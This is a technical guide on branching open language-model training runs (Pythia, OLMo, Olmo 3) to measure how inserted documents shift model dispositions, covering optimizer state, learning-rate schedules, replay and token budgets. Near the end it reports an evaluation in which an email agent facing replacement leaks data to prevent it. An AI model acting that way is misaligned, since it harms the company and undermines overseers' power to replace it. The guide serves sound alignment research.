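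Several of these have caused trouble with Pythia. In instructions archived on Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI warns that people sometimes end up with the wrong tokenizer, for reasons its developers could not find. EleutherAI trained the 1-billion-parameter model in a different 16-bit number format from the others because the usual one, fp16, caused a loss spike late in training that the run could not recover from. In the first version of the suite, checkpoints labeled "step 1000" for three of the model sizes come from update 500, because those runs used batches twice as large. Restarting the schedule at its peak for the last 7% of Pythia's training would make the learning rate about nine times too high.

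Batch size is easy to get wrong on a smaller cluster. If each GPU holds a complete model, then

batch size = GPUs × sequences per GPU × accumulation steps

where accumulation means processing a batch in several parts and adding up the gradients before the update. Pythia's batches had 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. A researcher with 8 GPUs that can each hold 8 sequences needs 16 accumulation steps.

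Developers usually pack training data by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into sequences of equal length. Adding one document shifts everything after it, so the researcher should replace existing text with the same number of tokens. Data pipelines can also contain less obvious steps. For example, MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, which feeds Olmo 3's training text to a different training library, has an option to mask sequences with too much repetition.

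### The optimizer's two running averages

Most developers of language models use an optimizer called AdamW. For a single weight θ with gradient gₜ at update t, it computes

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η × [m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) + λθₜ₋₁]

Here m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Both start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so AdamW corrects them with m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ). The learning rate is η, λ sets a slight pull of the weights toward zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Typical values for language models are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95.

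Suppose a researcher resumes from the weights alone, with both averages and the update count at zero. After the first batch, m is 0.1g and v is 0.05g². The corrections divide these by 0.1 and 0.05, which leaves g and g². The update then divides g by the square root of g², which gives either 1 or −1. Every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient was.

In an uninterrupted run, the average m would have cancelled much of the noise in the gradients. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) update, excluding the pull toward zero, for a weight whose gradient is pure noise, with a constant size and a random sign.

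| Updates since the restart | Averages start at zero | Averages restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 × η | 0.23 × η |
| 2 | 0.71 × η | 0.23 × η |
| 5 | 0.45 × η | 0.23 × η |
| 10 | 0.33 × η | 0.23 × η |
| 20 | 0.26 × η | 0.23 × η |

The first update after the reset is more than four times too large, and most of the excess is gone after 20 updates. A weight whose gradient always has the same sign and size would move by η with or without the reset, so the restart mainly adds noise. The result can be worse if the software resets the averages but keeps the old update count, because the bias corrections then do almost nothing. With β₂ = 0.999, a common default, the first update is then 0.1 / √0.001, or about 3.2 times the learning rate.

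Restored averages also carry gradients from the old text into the first updates on the new text, and gradients from each new batch into later updates. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a model's loss on a batch was lowest about 25 updates after training on it, and they suspect the running average of gradients is the cause. A test immediately after the last altered batch may therefore be slightly too early to catch the effect at its peak.

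### Testing the setup on unaltered data

Before changing any documents, the researcher should check that the setup can reproduce a stretch of the original run:

1. Download the starting checkpoint and the next one from the same run. Verify the files, and make sure that the two sets of weights differ.
2. Restore everything in the first table, and compare the loss on the next original batch with the developer's log.
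3. Train on the original batches up to the next released checkpoint.
4. Compare the result with that checkpoint on held-out loss, benchmarks and weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times to measure how much the result varies.
6. Replace the chosen documents, return to the same starting state and train the treated arm.

The first step is worth taking because *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an account of one person's attempts to repeat part of that training, describes released files in which every supposed checkpoint was a copy of the same finished model. Anyone who branched from the supposed halfway checkpoint would have started from the end of the run. EleutherAI has since begun fixing the files.

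The same account describes a run that started from Pythia's released initial weights, where the optimizer's averages are zero as in the original run, and trained on the original text. Its weights never exactly matched the next released checkpoints. The number of gradient accumulation steps made the most difference, probably because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Increasing it from 8 to 32 raised the distance from the released weights from 2.63 to 3.93. The type of GPU and the software version had little effect.

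The test also revealed a probable error in the documentation. EleutherAI describes one 2.8-billion-parameter model as trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, Pythia's text collection. But training on the ordinary version consistently produced weights closer to the released ones. A 70-million-parameter model with no known problem showed the opposite pattern, as expected. The author calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive.

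Comparing weights works best over a short stretch. After 128 updates of the smaller model, the distance from the released weights was 3.9 with the right text and 5.1 with the wrong text, a difference of 30%. After 1,000 updates the distances were 113 and 122, only 7% apart, because even the correct replay had drifted a long way. Cosine similarity is also easy to misread, since it came to at least 0.99998 for the larger model with either version of the text. A more useful measure compares the error with how far the original run moved:

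relative error = ‖replayed weights − released weights‖ / ‖released weights − starting weights‖

A perfect replay scores 0, and two runs that moved equally far in unrelated directions would score about 1.4. In a study of behavior, a moderate error in the weights is probably acceptable if the replay's loss and benchmark scores match the original run's, because different weights can produce nearly the same behavior.

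### How large an effect has to be

Any difference that remains after the setup passes is noise, and the researcher has to detect an effect against it. In their question-answering experiments, Nadkarni and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points across three reruns on unaltered text. They had selected questions that the model had only just learned, so results on a broader test would probably vary less.

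If s is the standard deviation between reruns and each arm has n runs, the standard error of the difference between the arms is

s × √(2/n)

With s = 3 points and three runs per arm, this is about 2.4 points. An effect would need to be about 7 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level, because so few runs also give an uncertain estimate of s.

Bordt and Pawelczyk used a method that takes less compute because it needs only one run. They trained for 2,000 updates without altering the text, tested the model every 100 updates, and drew a band twice as wide as the range of the 20 scores. The band measures how much a score fluctuates during that run rather than how much separate runs differ. Their claim of 95% coverage also assumes that the 20 scores are independent, which is doubtful because each tested model was trained further from the previous one.

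Neither method captures the effect of document order, which a researcher should account for before claiming that a kind of document generally has some effect. Released models provide some of that information without any training. For each of its 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, the Allen Institute for AI ran the last stage three times from the same checkpoint in different orders, and its *OLMo* repository links to all six results. Testing a disposition in each set of three would give a rough idea of how much order matters. To estimate variation in from-scratch training, a researcher can use EleutherAI's versions of a small Pythia model that differ only in their initial weights.

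### Ten experiments in one reconstructed run

Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model from scratch, rather than repeating only the stretch between two checkpoints. They used the same initial weights, batches and document order as the original run, apart from the text that their ten experiments changed.

The original run was planned for 4 trillion tokens, and its learning rate was still high at 210 billion tokens, where the researchers ended their branch. They therefore followed the original schedule for 90,000 updates and then lowered the rate to zero over the last 10,000. As a fair control, they took the original checkpoint at update 90,000 and trained it on unaltered text while lowering the rate in the same way. Any researcher who stops a branch early can do the same.

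The altered and unaltered runs stayed close. The final validation loss was 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without them, and accuracy on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions was 55.2% and 55.5%, respectively. Even after 70% of training, the two training losses rose and fell together from batch to batch. This is good evidence that researchers can rebuild a public run accurately. Overall loss is also a poor way to detect an intervention's effect, because it barely changed even though the altered run taught the model fictional facts and a planted behavior.

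Training took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Split across ten experiments, that is 288 GPU-hours each, not counting the control's short ending, so sharing a run can make training from scratch practical. Sharing only works if the experiments do not affect each other's results.

To check this in advance, Bordt and Pawelczyk resumed a released checkpoint with its saved optimizer state and trained it for 100 updates, with text from one experiment replacing about 1% of the data. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments and repeated the process for each one. If Yᵢ is the outcome of experiment i, the interference from experiment j is

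Yᵢ(with the text of j) − Yᵢ(with unaltered text)

Their finding of almost no interference covers nine of the ten experiments, because the tenth depends on certain texts being absent from the whole run. A later checkpoint and models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave similar results. The method can detect interference. For example, training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, by 6.2 points.

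That positive result is a reason for caution in research on dispositions. Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend sharing a run among experiments that make small changes with specific effects, and advise care when two experiments target similar behavior. Documents about honest AI systems and documents about AI systems that accept shutdown are probably more like the two ARC tests than like a watermark and a set of arithmetic problems. Researchers should test such collections for interference before combining them.

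The short runs also show a limit of resuming without a warmup. Validation loss rose slightly when the new text made up 5% of the data, and the researchers caution that a sudden shift in the data can destabilize training. Training with a high share of new text may therefore need a more gradual start in both arms.

The software *Pretrain Experiments* continues training OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 checkpoints with texts inserted at precise positions. It requires modified copies of the OLMo developers' training code, which its *Installation* page links to. The *Quickstart* example adds benchmark questions to 100 updates of Olmo 3's midtraining and tests the model before and after. As a control, the researcher should also run the same configuration without the added texts.

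### What the open families release

| Family | Optimizer state | Text and order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | All 154 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model; confirm for other sizes | Tokenized files in the original order, and a tool for viewing batches |
| OLMo 2 | In the developer's own checkpoint format | Data files and settings for each stage |
| Olmo 3 | In the developer's own checkpoint format | Tokenized text and official training scripts |
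| Marin | Confirm for each checkpoint | Confirm for each run; experiment reports and logs are public |

Under Pythia's older instructions, the optimizer state is available only for the final checkpoint, and researchers can email to ask for the rest. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* now includes it for every checkpoint of the 1B model. Researchers need these original training files because the more popular Hugging Face versions are meant for running the model and omit the optimizer state.

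AI2 releases OLMo 2 checkpoints at least every 1,000 updates. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models used an older training program, and their settings do not work in the newer one, OLMo-core, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. OLMo-core includes official scripts for the largest OLMo 2 model and for Olmo 3, and AI2 (2025) lists these scripts by model. OLMo-core can also reload a checkpoint on a different number of GPUs. But its *Source code for olmo_core.train.checkpoint* shows that loading the optimizer state is optional, so the researcher should confirm that it loaded.

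Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* link to discussions and training logs that help reconstruct a run's settings. Whether the run can be branched faithfully depends on which of its files are available.

### When only the weights exist

Some models have no optimizer state to release. The final 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model averages the weights from the three last-stage runs, so no single training run ends at those weights. To branch faithfully, a researcher should start from a checkpoint of one of those three runs.

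If there is no such alternative, the researcher can rebuild the averages m and v by processing ordinary training batches with the learning rate at zero, which keeps the weights fixed. With β₂ = 0.95, starting v at zero lowers it by only about 0.6% after 100 updates, but with β₂ = 0.999 it would take thousands of updates to get that close. The new averages will not equal the lost ones, but they should be similar if the batches come from the same mix.

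A researcher can also train on unaltered text until the disturbance has passed, save the weights and the new optimizer state, and start both arms from there. The researcher needs to do this settling run only once, and neither arm trains on its own documents while the updates are abnormally large.

Without the original data order, nobody can replay the run to the next checkpoint. The researcher can still check that training on unaltered text doesn't damage held-out loss or benchmark scores, and can repeat that control run with several document orders to measure the noise. Even with a perfect optimizer state, continuing a finished model isn't easy, because the researcher usually has to rewarm the learning rate.

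## Setting the learning rate and the share of old data

Developers have usually lowered a model's learning rate almost to zero by the time they release it. A researcher who continues training must decide how far to raise the rate, how to lower it afterwards, and how much text like the original data to mix in. These choices affect the model regardless of what the new documents contain.

### Why a finished model is hard to move

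The size of every update is proportional to the learning rate, so a model at the end of its schedule barely responds to new text. Under the common cosine schedule, the rate first rises in a straight line for W updates. At any later update t, out of T in total, it is

ηₜ = η_min + ½ × (η_max − η_min) × [1 + cos(π × (t − W) / (T − W))]

The cosine starts at 1, which gives the peak rate η_max, and ends at −1, which gives the final rate η_min. Developers commonly end pretraining at about 10% of the peak, and midtraining often lowers the rate further. Olmo 3's learning rate reached zero at the end of midtraining, so continuing to train at that rate would not change the weights.

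Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much a low learning rate limits later learning. They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and then midtrained them on the same data mix. One model kept the peak rate throughout pretraining and lowered it to zero during midtraining. Another lowered the rate along a cosine curve to 10% of the peak during pretraining and continued down from there during midtraining. After midtraining, the second model's loss was 0.084 higher and its average benchmark score was 10.1 points lower. A third model had the same low midtraining rate as the second but a shorter decay before it, and it was only 5.6 points behind the first, so part of the 10.1-point gap arose during pretraining.

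Lowering the rate also leaves a model in a sharper region, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more quickly. Yano and colleagues found that sharpness was two to three times as high in 1-billion-parameter models whose rate had decayed as in one whose rate had stayed constant. Large updates can therefore easily damage a finished model, but it is hard to change with small ones.

### The main schedules

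After rewarming, researchers usually lower the rate along another cosine curve (re-decay). They can also hold the rate constant, or lower it further from its final value without rewarming.

Developers can avoid the problem by planning for later training. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the rate rises to its peak, stays there until update S, and then falls quickly:

ηₜ = η_min + (η_max − η_min) × (T − t) / (T − S)

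The learning rate is still high just before update S, so a later run can continue from a checkpoint saved then without rewarming. "Infinite" schedules are similar, but the rate first drops from its peak to a moderate value, then stays there for as long as developers want to keep training.

| Schedule for the further training | Learning from new text | Forgetting of old text |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at the final low rate | Slow, especially on very different text | Least |
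| Constant at the original peak | Limited, because the rate never comes down | Large |
| Decay from the final rate, no rewarming | Good when the text is mostly familiar | Probably small |
| Rewarming and re-decay | Most, in long runs on a new corpus | Large without replay |
| Resumption before the decay | Close to rewarming | Less than with rewarming |

### What rewarming does

The first detailed experiments on rewarming used a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, trained it without replay on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources. They raised the learning rate to 1.5, 3 or 6 × 10⁻⁴ and then lowered it to a tenth of that peak. All three models ended with a lower loss on SlimPajama than a model trained on it from scratch.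 Higher peaks lowered the loss on SlimPajama but raised it on the Pile.

Gupta and colleagues tried warmups from zero to 2% of the run and found similar losses after 50 billion tokens, although skipping the warmup caused a brief spike in the loss. Starting from earlier Pythia checkpoints, saved when the learning rate was still higher, did not help. Those checkpoints had also been trained on less text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rate.

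During the first 100 billion tokens, their model with a constant learning rate had a lower loss on the new text than the rewarmed models. This is weak evidence against rewarming in short experiments, because the rewarmed models were still early in a decay planned for 240 billion tokens. A shorter rewarmed run that completed its own decay would probably have compared better with the constant rate.

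Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, extended this work to a 10-billion-parameter model, a German corpus and replay. They also separated the effect of rewarming the learning rate from that of the new text by rewarming it while continuing to train a model on the Pile, its original training data. The table shows the peak increase in loss on the Pile.

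| New peak rate | Further training on the Pile | Further training on SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 | 0.45 |

Changing the corpus added about 0.25 to the loss at either peak learning rate, and the rest of the increase appeared even when the text stayed the same. Ibrahim and colleagues reset the optimizer state before every run, but the loss rose only in the runs that raised the learning rate, so the reset alone can't explain the increase.

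The loss on the Pile recovered slowly, but the published curves cover only the first 100 billion tokens of a 300-billion-token schedule, when the learning rate was still nearly 80% of its peak. A run that finishes its decay might recover much more. Even then, a similar loss would not guarantee that the model behaves as it did before continued pretraining.

### How much old text to replay

Ibrahim and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed, so each replayed token took the place of a new one. Before continued pretraining, their 405-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.17 on the Pile. The table gives the losses afterwards, and its last row is for models trained from scratch on both datasets combined.

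| Share of replay | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| From scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

For SlimPajama, 1% replay prevented about two-thirds of the forgetting. German differed much more from the original text and needed more replay. The researchers settled on 5% for SlimPajama and 25% for German, because larger shares left less room for new text and improved the average loss only slightly. Replay at 50% slowed learning noticeably, but the loss on the new text was still close to the from-scratch model's for SlimPajama (2.54 against 2.53) and slightly lower for German.

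With those shares, continued training nearly matched training from scratch on the old and new data combined. When the new data was SlimPajama, the average loss was 2.37 with continued training and 2.35 from scratch. When it was German, both losses were 1.75. The 10-billion-parameter model, with 5% replay of the Pile, had an average loss of 1.89, compared with 1.87 from scratch, and averaged 47.7% on 13 benchmark measures, compared with 48.0%.

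Despite those similar averages, the models differed widely on MMLU. The from-scratch model scored 37.8% and the continued model 28.8%, only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the cause was the limited amount of training data, and each result comes from a single run. Still, two models can match on average while one has an ability that the other lacks, so a researcher who cares about a particular behavior needs to measure it directly.

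### When rewarming did not help

Later in 2024, *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, by Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues at NVIDIA, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They started with a 15-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 8 trillion tokens while its learning rate fell from 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. They trained it on 300 billion more tokens, mostly from the original sources but with more weight on the better ones, and added question-and-answer text near the end.

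| Schedule | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 48.9 |
| Decay from 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ to a tenth of it | 54.8 |
| Decay from 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ to a hundredth of it | 55.7 |
| Decay from 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero | 55.4 |
| Warmup to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, then decay | 55.1 |
| Warmup to 6.75 × 10⁻⁵, then decay | 54.8 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 52.8 |

Parmar and colleagues recommend starting at the final rate and lowering it from there, because every schedule with a warmup did worse than the best one without. The evidence against warmup is weaker than the recommendation implies, since the differences are less than a point and come almost entirely from one test, of mathematics in Spanish, Japanese and Thai. On the other three tests, the warmed-up models were about as good or slightly better. The evidence against warmup-stable-decay is stronger, because the model trained with it did worse on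 all four tests.

The two groups also tested different things:

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Parmar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 405 million and 10 billion parameters | 15 billion parameters |
| Earlier training | 300 billion tokens | 8 trillion tokens |
| New text | A newer web corpus, or German | Mostly the original sources |
| Further training, compared with earlier training | 67 to 100% | About 4% |
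| Highest new peak, compared with the final rate | 20 times | 1.5 times |
| Main measure | Loss on old and new text | Benchmark scores |

Parmar and colleagues never raised the learning rate to anywhere near its original peak, so they did not test rewarming as Ibrahim and colleagues meant it. They also had less reason to, because most of their text was already familiar to the model, and the model could lose many skills with relatively little further training in which to recover them. Ibrahim and colleagues' models had a whole new corpus to learn and hundreds of billions of tokens in which to learn it. Even in their experiments, a constant low rate beat a constant high one on SlimPajama, where the text differed little from the original training data.

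Experiments on dispositions fall between these cases. The run is tiny compared with the original training, as in Parmar and colleagues' study, but the added documents may be unlike most of what the model has seen. A moderate peak learning rate is a reasonable starting point, although nobody has systematically compared peak rates for this purpose.

Parmar and colleagues also found that results depend on when new text is introduced in the learning rate schedule. Switching to the question-and-answer mix when the learning rate had fallen to a fifth of its starting value gave an average score of 56.1, compared with 52.8 when the mix was used from the beginning and 54.6 when the switch came at a fiftieth of the starting value. If a researcher puts all the altered documents at the end of a run, their effect depends partly on how low the rate is by then.

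### A formula for the schedule and the text

More recent work has tried to predict these tradeoffs. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the loss of models with 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters:

L = L₀ + A × (S₁ + S₂)⁻ᵃ − C₁D₁ − C₂D₂ + B × [1 − (1 + E × S₂)⁻ᵇ]

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all the original updates, and S₂ is the same sum for the further training. D₁ and D₂ measure how much the rate decayed in each stage. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The terms before B describe the loss if the model continued on its original text. More training lowers this loss, and so does decaying the learning rate. The last term adds the effect of changing the text, which raises the loss on old text and lowers it on new text.

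The formula measures the amount of training by the sum of the learning rates rather than the number of tokens, so two runs on the same billion tokens can change the model by very different amounts. Wang and colleagues also found that the effect of changing the training text followed the same curve no matter when in pretraining the change happened, and that replay reduced the effect.

Models whose learning rate had decayed less before the switch ended with a lower loss on the new text, with or without rewarming. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers release a version saved before the final decay. The formula can also fit a model whose training history is private. Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B by treating the unknown quantities as constants to fit and substituting a public web collection for the original text. But the formula predicts only loss, so researchers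 cannot use it to determine which schedule will produce the same disposition as training from scratch.

### Resuming before the decay

Ibrahim and colleagues tested infinite schedules only on more text of the same kind. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) describes a harder test, in which a 570-million-parameter model trained on web text, then code, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. One version rewarmed the learning rate for each new corpus. The others resumed from a checkpoint saved before the decay, at a constant rate of 1 or 2 × 10⁻⁴, with a decay at the end.

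Resuming training from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decay reduced forgetting, but the model learned code slightly less well. The table gives the average score on seven English benchmarks after the code stage.

| Schedule | No replay | 50% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarming and re-decay | 38.6% | 46.4% |
| Resumption at 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 40.1% | 46.4% |
| Resumption at 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 39.3% | 46.8% |

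Replay raised the scores by 6 to 8 points, while the choice of schedule changed them by at most 1.5. A researcher who can't find a checkpoint from before the decay therefore loses fairly little in general skill by rewarming, as long as there is suitable text to replay. A pre-decay checkpoint is still better when one exists, because the learning rate can then decay during the experimental run. Minder and colleagues did this with their own model. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a large commercial example, in which DeepSeek continued training from a pre-decay checkpoint with 30% replay.

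### Mixed or purely specialized text

Replay may help a model learn the new material as well as retain the old. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* trained small Pythia models on 128 billion tokens, mostly of general web text. One version switched early in training to a mix with 20% code, while another switched entirely to code for the last part of training. The paper then fine-tuned the models on Python and measured their loss on Python and on the original web text.

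| Model | Text added in pretraining | Python loss | Web text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | None | 2.656 | 6.152 |
| 70 million parameters | 20% code | 2.504 | 6.032 |
| 70 million parameters | 100% code, late | 2.530 | 6.109 |
| 160 million parameters | None | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| 160 million parameters | 20% code | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| 160 million parameters | 100% code, late | 2.219 | 5.369 |

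The mixed text did better on both measures. Experiments with mathematics gave similar results, except in one case where the model without any added mathematics retained slightly more. The mixed arm's earlier start might explain its advantage over pure code, because the mix began after 12.6 billion tokens and the switch to pure code only after 83 billion. The amount of code can't explain it, since the mixed arm trained on about 23 billion tokens of code and the pure-code arm on about 45 billion.

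A second experiment varied both when code was introduced and its share of the data. A share of 80% worked best when code was introduced early, but did much worse than 10% when it was introduced after 105 billion tokens. The researchers suggest that the models had become less able to adapt by then. The learning rate had also completed more than 90% of its decay, which could explain why late code helped less, but not why a larger share did worse. A very high share of new documents is therefore a poor way to make up for introducing them late.

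### What the control arm has to match

Rewarming the learning rate changes a model even when the text stays the same, so the control arm needs the same learning rate at every update and the same replayed documents in the same positions.

Matching the arms on their final loss would not be enough, because models with the same loss can differ in how much they have forgotten. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at a range of constant rates and compared them at the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates had forgotten more of their general skills, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the original. Within a single update, doubling the rate roughly doubled this movement but less than doubled the improvement in loss. Many small updates could therefore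 reach the same loss as fewer large ones while moving the representations less.

Much of the movement took place near the start of fine-tuning, when the loss was still similar at all the learning rates. Because these were fine-tuning experiments, the numbers may not apply to training on ordinary text, but they are a reason to expect that the schedule of even a short run can have a lasting effect.

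The choice of schedule matters even with a matched control. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the effect of changing the text depends on S₂, the sum of the learning rates in the further training. Raising the peak increases S₂, so the same documents will usually have a larger effect on the loss, and they may also have a larger effect on behavior. A researcher should report the whole schedule with the result, and ideally repeat both arms at a second peak rate. If the documents reduce misaligned answers at one peak and increase them at another, neither result is a reliable estimate of the from-scratch effect.

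### A worked schedule for 7 billion parameters and 1 billion tokens

Suppose a researcher wants to add 500 million tokens of new documents to a finished 7-billion-parameter base model with settings like Olmo 3's. With batches of 4.2 million tokens, 240 updates cover almost exactly a billion tokens. The following settings are a starting point and not a tested optimum:

- **Peak rate:** 1 × 10⁻⁴, a third of the pretraining peak. This is higher than the 10% that Wang and colleagues give as an example of common practice, and lower than the 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ that Tice and colleagues used.
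- **Warmup:** 24 updates, or 10% of the run. The usual 1% would be only two updates, too few for the optimizer's running averages to settle.
- **Decay:** a cosine curve to zero over the other 216 updates.
- **Replay:** half of every batch, as in Tice and colleagues' continued runs. Ibrahim and colleagues needed less, but a set of synthetic documents is much narrower than a web corpus.

With η_min = 0, W = 24 and T = 240, the cosine formula gives these rates:

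| Update | Tokens so far | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 million | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 24 | 101 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 78 | 327 million | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 132 | 554 million | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 186 | 780 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 240 | 1.007 billion | 0 |

The researcher should spread the new documents evenly over all 240 batches so that their effect does not depend on one part of the schedule. The control arm is the same, except that other documents of the same total length replace the new ones.

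Before training the treated arm, the researcher can run the control at peak learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, at roughly 26 GPU-hours each. A sensible choice is the highest peak that keeps the control's benchmark scores and its loss on old text close to the starting model's. Choosing on the control alone prevents the researcher from picking the peak that gives the most striking result. The treated arm's loss on new documents held back from training will then show whether the rate was high enough for the model to learn from the rest. If that loss hardly falls, a lack of change in behavior is weak evidence about the documents' effect.

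The researcher should run the main tests on both arms after update 240, because the learning rate is still above half its peak halfway through the run. To measure the effect of 500 million tokens, the researcher would need new runs in which the learning rate finishes decaying at that point.

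## Deciding how many tokens to train on

A billion tokens is a convenient length for a continued run, but nobody has shown it is the right one. Researchers have changed models' dispositions with as few as 3 million tokens of new text and as many as 21 billion. The range is this wide partly because the models and documents differ, and partly because "token budget" has several meanings.

### What counts as the dose

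The table separates six quantities that people call the token budget. In the example, Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on documents about their fictional dispatch charter.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unique intervention tokens | Length of the new documents, counted once | 47.5 million |
| Repetitions | Passes through those documents | 4 |
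| Dose | Unique tokens × passes | 190 million |
| Share of the mix | New documents as a part of all the text | about 50% |
| Total tokens | New documents plus replay | about 380 million |
| Weighted dose | Each token multiplied by the learning rate in use at the time | about 1,000 |

Researchers should report both the total number of training tokens and the number of passes over the data, because a total of 190 million tokens could be 1.9 million tokens repeated a hundred times. Writing more documents is safer than repeating a few, since models in the specialist-text experiments began to overfit after about five passes.

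The documents' share of the training text matters when the aim is to imitate a from-scratch run, but a short run can't match both that share and the total number of document tokens. In Tice and colleagues' from-scratch runs, the documents made up 1% of the text, or 5.5 billion tokens. A continued run of one billion tokens with the same share would contain only 10 million document tokens. Matching the 5.5 billion at a 50% share would take a run of 11 billion tokens, one-fiftieth the length of the full run.

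It isn't clear whether it is better to match the number of documents or their share of the data. The number mattered more for the behaviors that Souly and colleagues planted. But Tice and colleagues did two late runs with equal doses, and the more concentrated one had the more lasting effect.

### The same tokens at two learning rates

Take the billion-token run from the worked schedule, with half documents and half replay. The sum of its learning rates is

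S = ½ × peak rate × number of updates

The weighted dose instead counts the new tokens in each batch:

weighted dose = Σ ηₜ × dₜ

where ηₜ is the learning rate at update t and dₜ is the number of new-document tokens in that batch.

| Peak rate | Tokens per batch | Updates | Sum of learning rates | Weighted dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 million | 240 | 0.0120 | 25,000 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 million | 240 | 0.0012 | 2,500 |
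| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.26 million | 3,840 | 0.0192 | 2,500 |

With AdamW, the sum is about the furthest a weight could move if every update were in the same direction. That distance is a tenth as large in the second run as in the first, although both models train on the same text.

The third run has the same low rate but batches one-sixteenth the size, as Baines and colleagues used. It makes 16 times as many updates, so its sum is larger than the first run's, but its weighted dose is only one-tenth as large. The two measures differ because smaller batches give noisier gradients, and much of the extra movement cancels out. The true difference is probably between the two.

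Both measures are rules of thumb. Researchers can use them to spot when two runs of equal length are very different, but not to predict how much a disposition will change. Nor can they use them to compare ordinary training with LoRA, which saves resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, usually at a much higher learning rate.

### Documents about a model's specification

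A specification, or spec, is a developer's description of how a model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic and its fellows program trained models on synthetic documents discussing a spec, then fine-tuned them on conversations that followed the spec.

The first test used two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B. One copy trained on documents that explained a taste for certain cheeses as a preference for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained it as a preference for American things. Both were then fine-tuned on the same conversations, which expressed those cheese preferences. Afterward, the first model's answers favored cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second model's answers to political questions were more pro-American. The comparison is well controlled because the two sets of documents were of the same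 kind and differed only in the explanation.

In the second test, an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this, for instance by leaking data. The spec for this test explained why fear of termination can distort judgment. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor fine-tuning on the spec | 68% | 54% |
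| Fine-tuning alone, with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

These figures average four training runs. Documents without the fine-tuning did much less well than the combination.

Li and colleagues then held the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 conversations. Combining documents with fine-tuning did better than fine-tuning alone at every size, except on Qwen3 with the most reasoning examples, where fine-tuning alone caught up and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. To do as well as the combination, fine-tuning alone needed about 40 times as many conversations on Qwen2.5. On Qwen3 it needed about 10 times as many with written reasoning and 60 times as many without. Because this test varied only the conversations, it doesn't show whether 4 million tokens of documents would have been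 enough.

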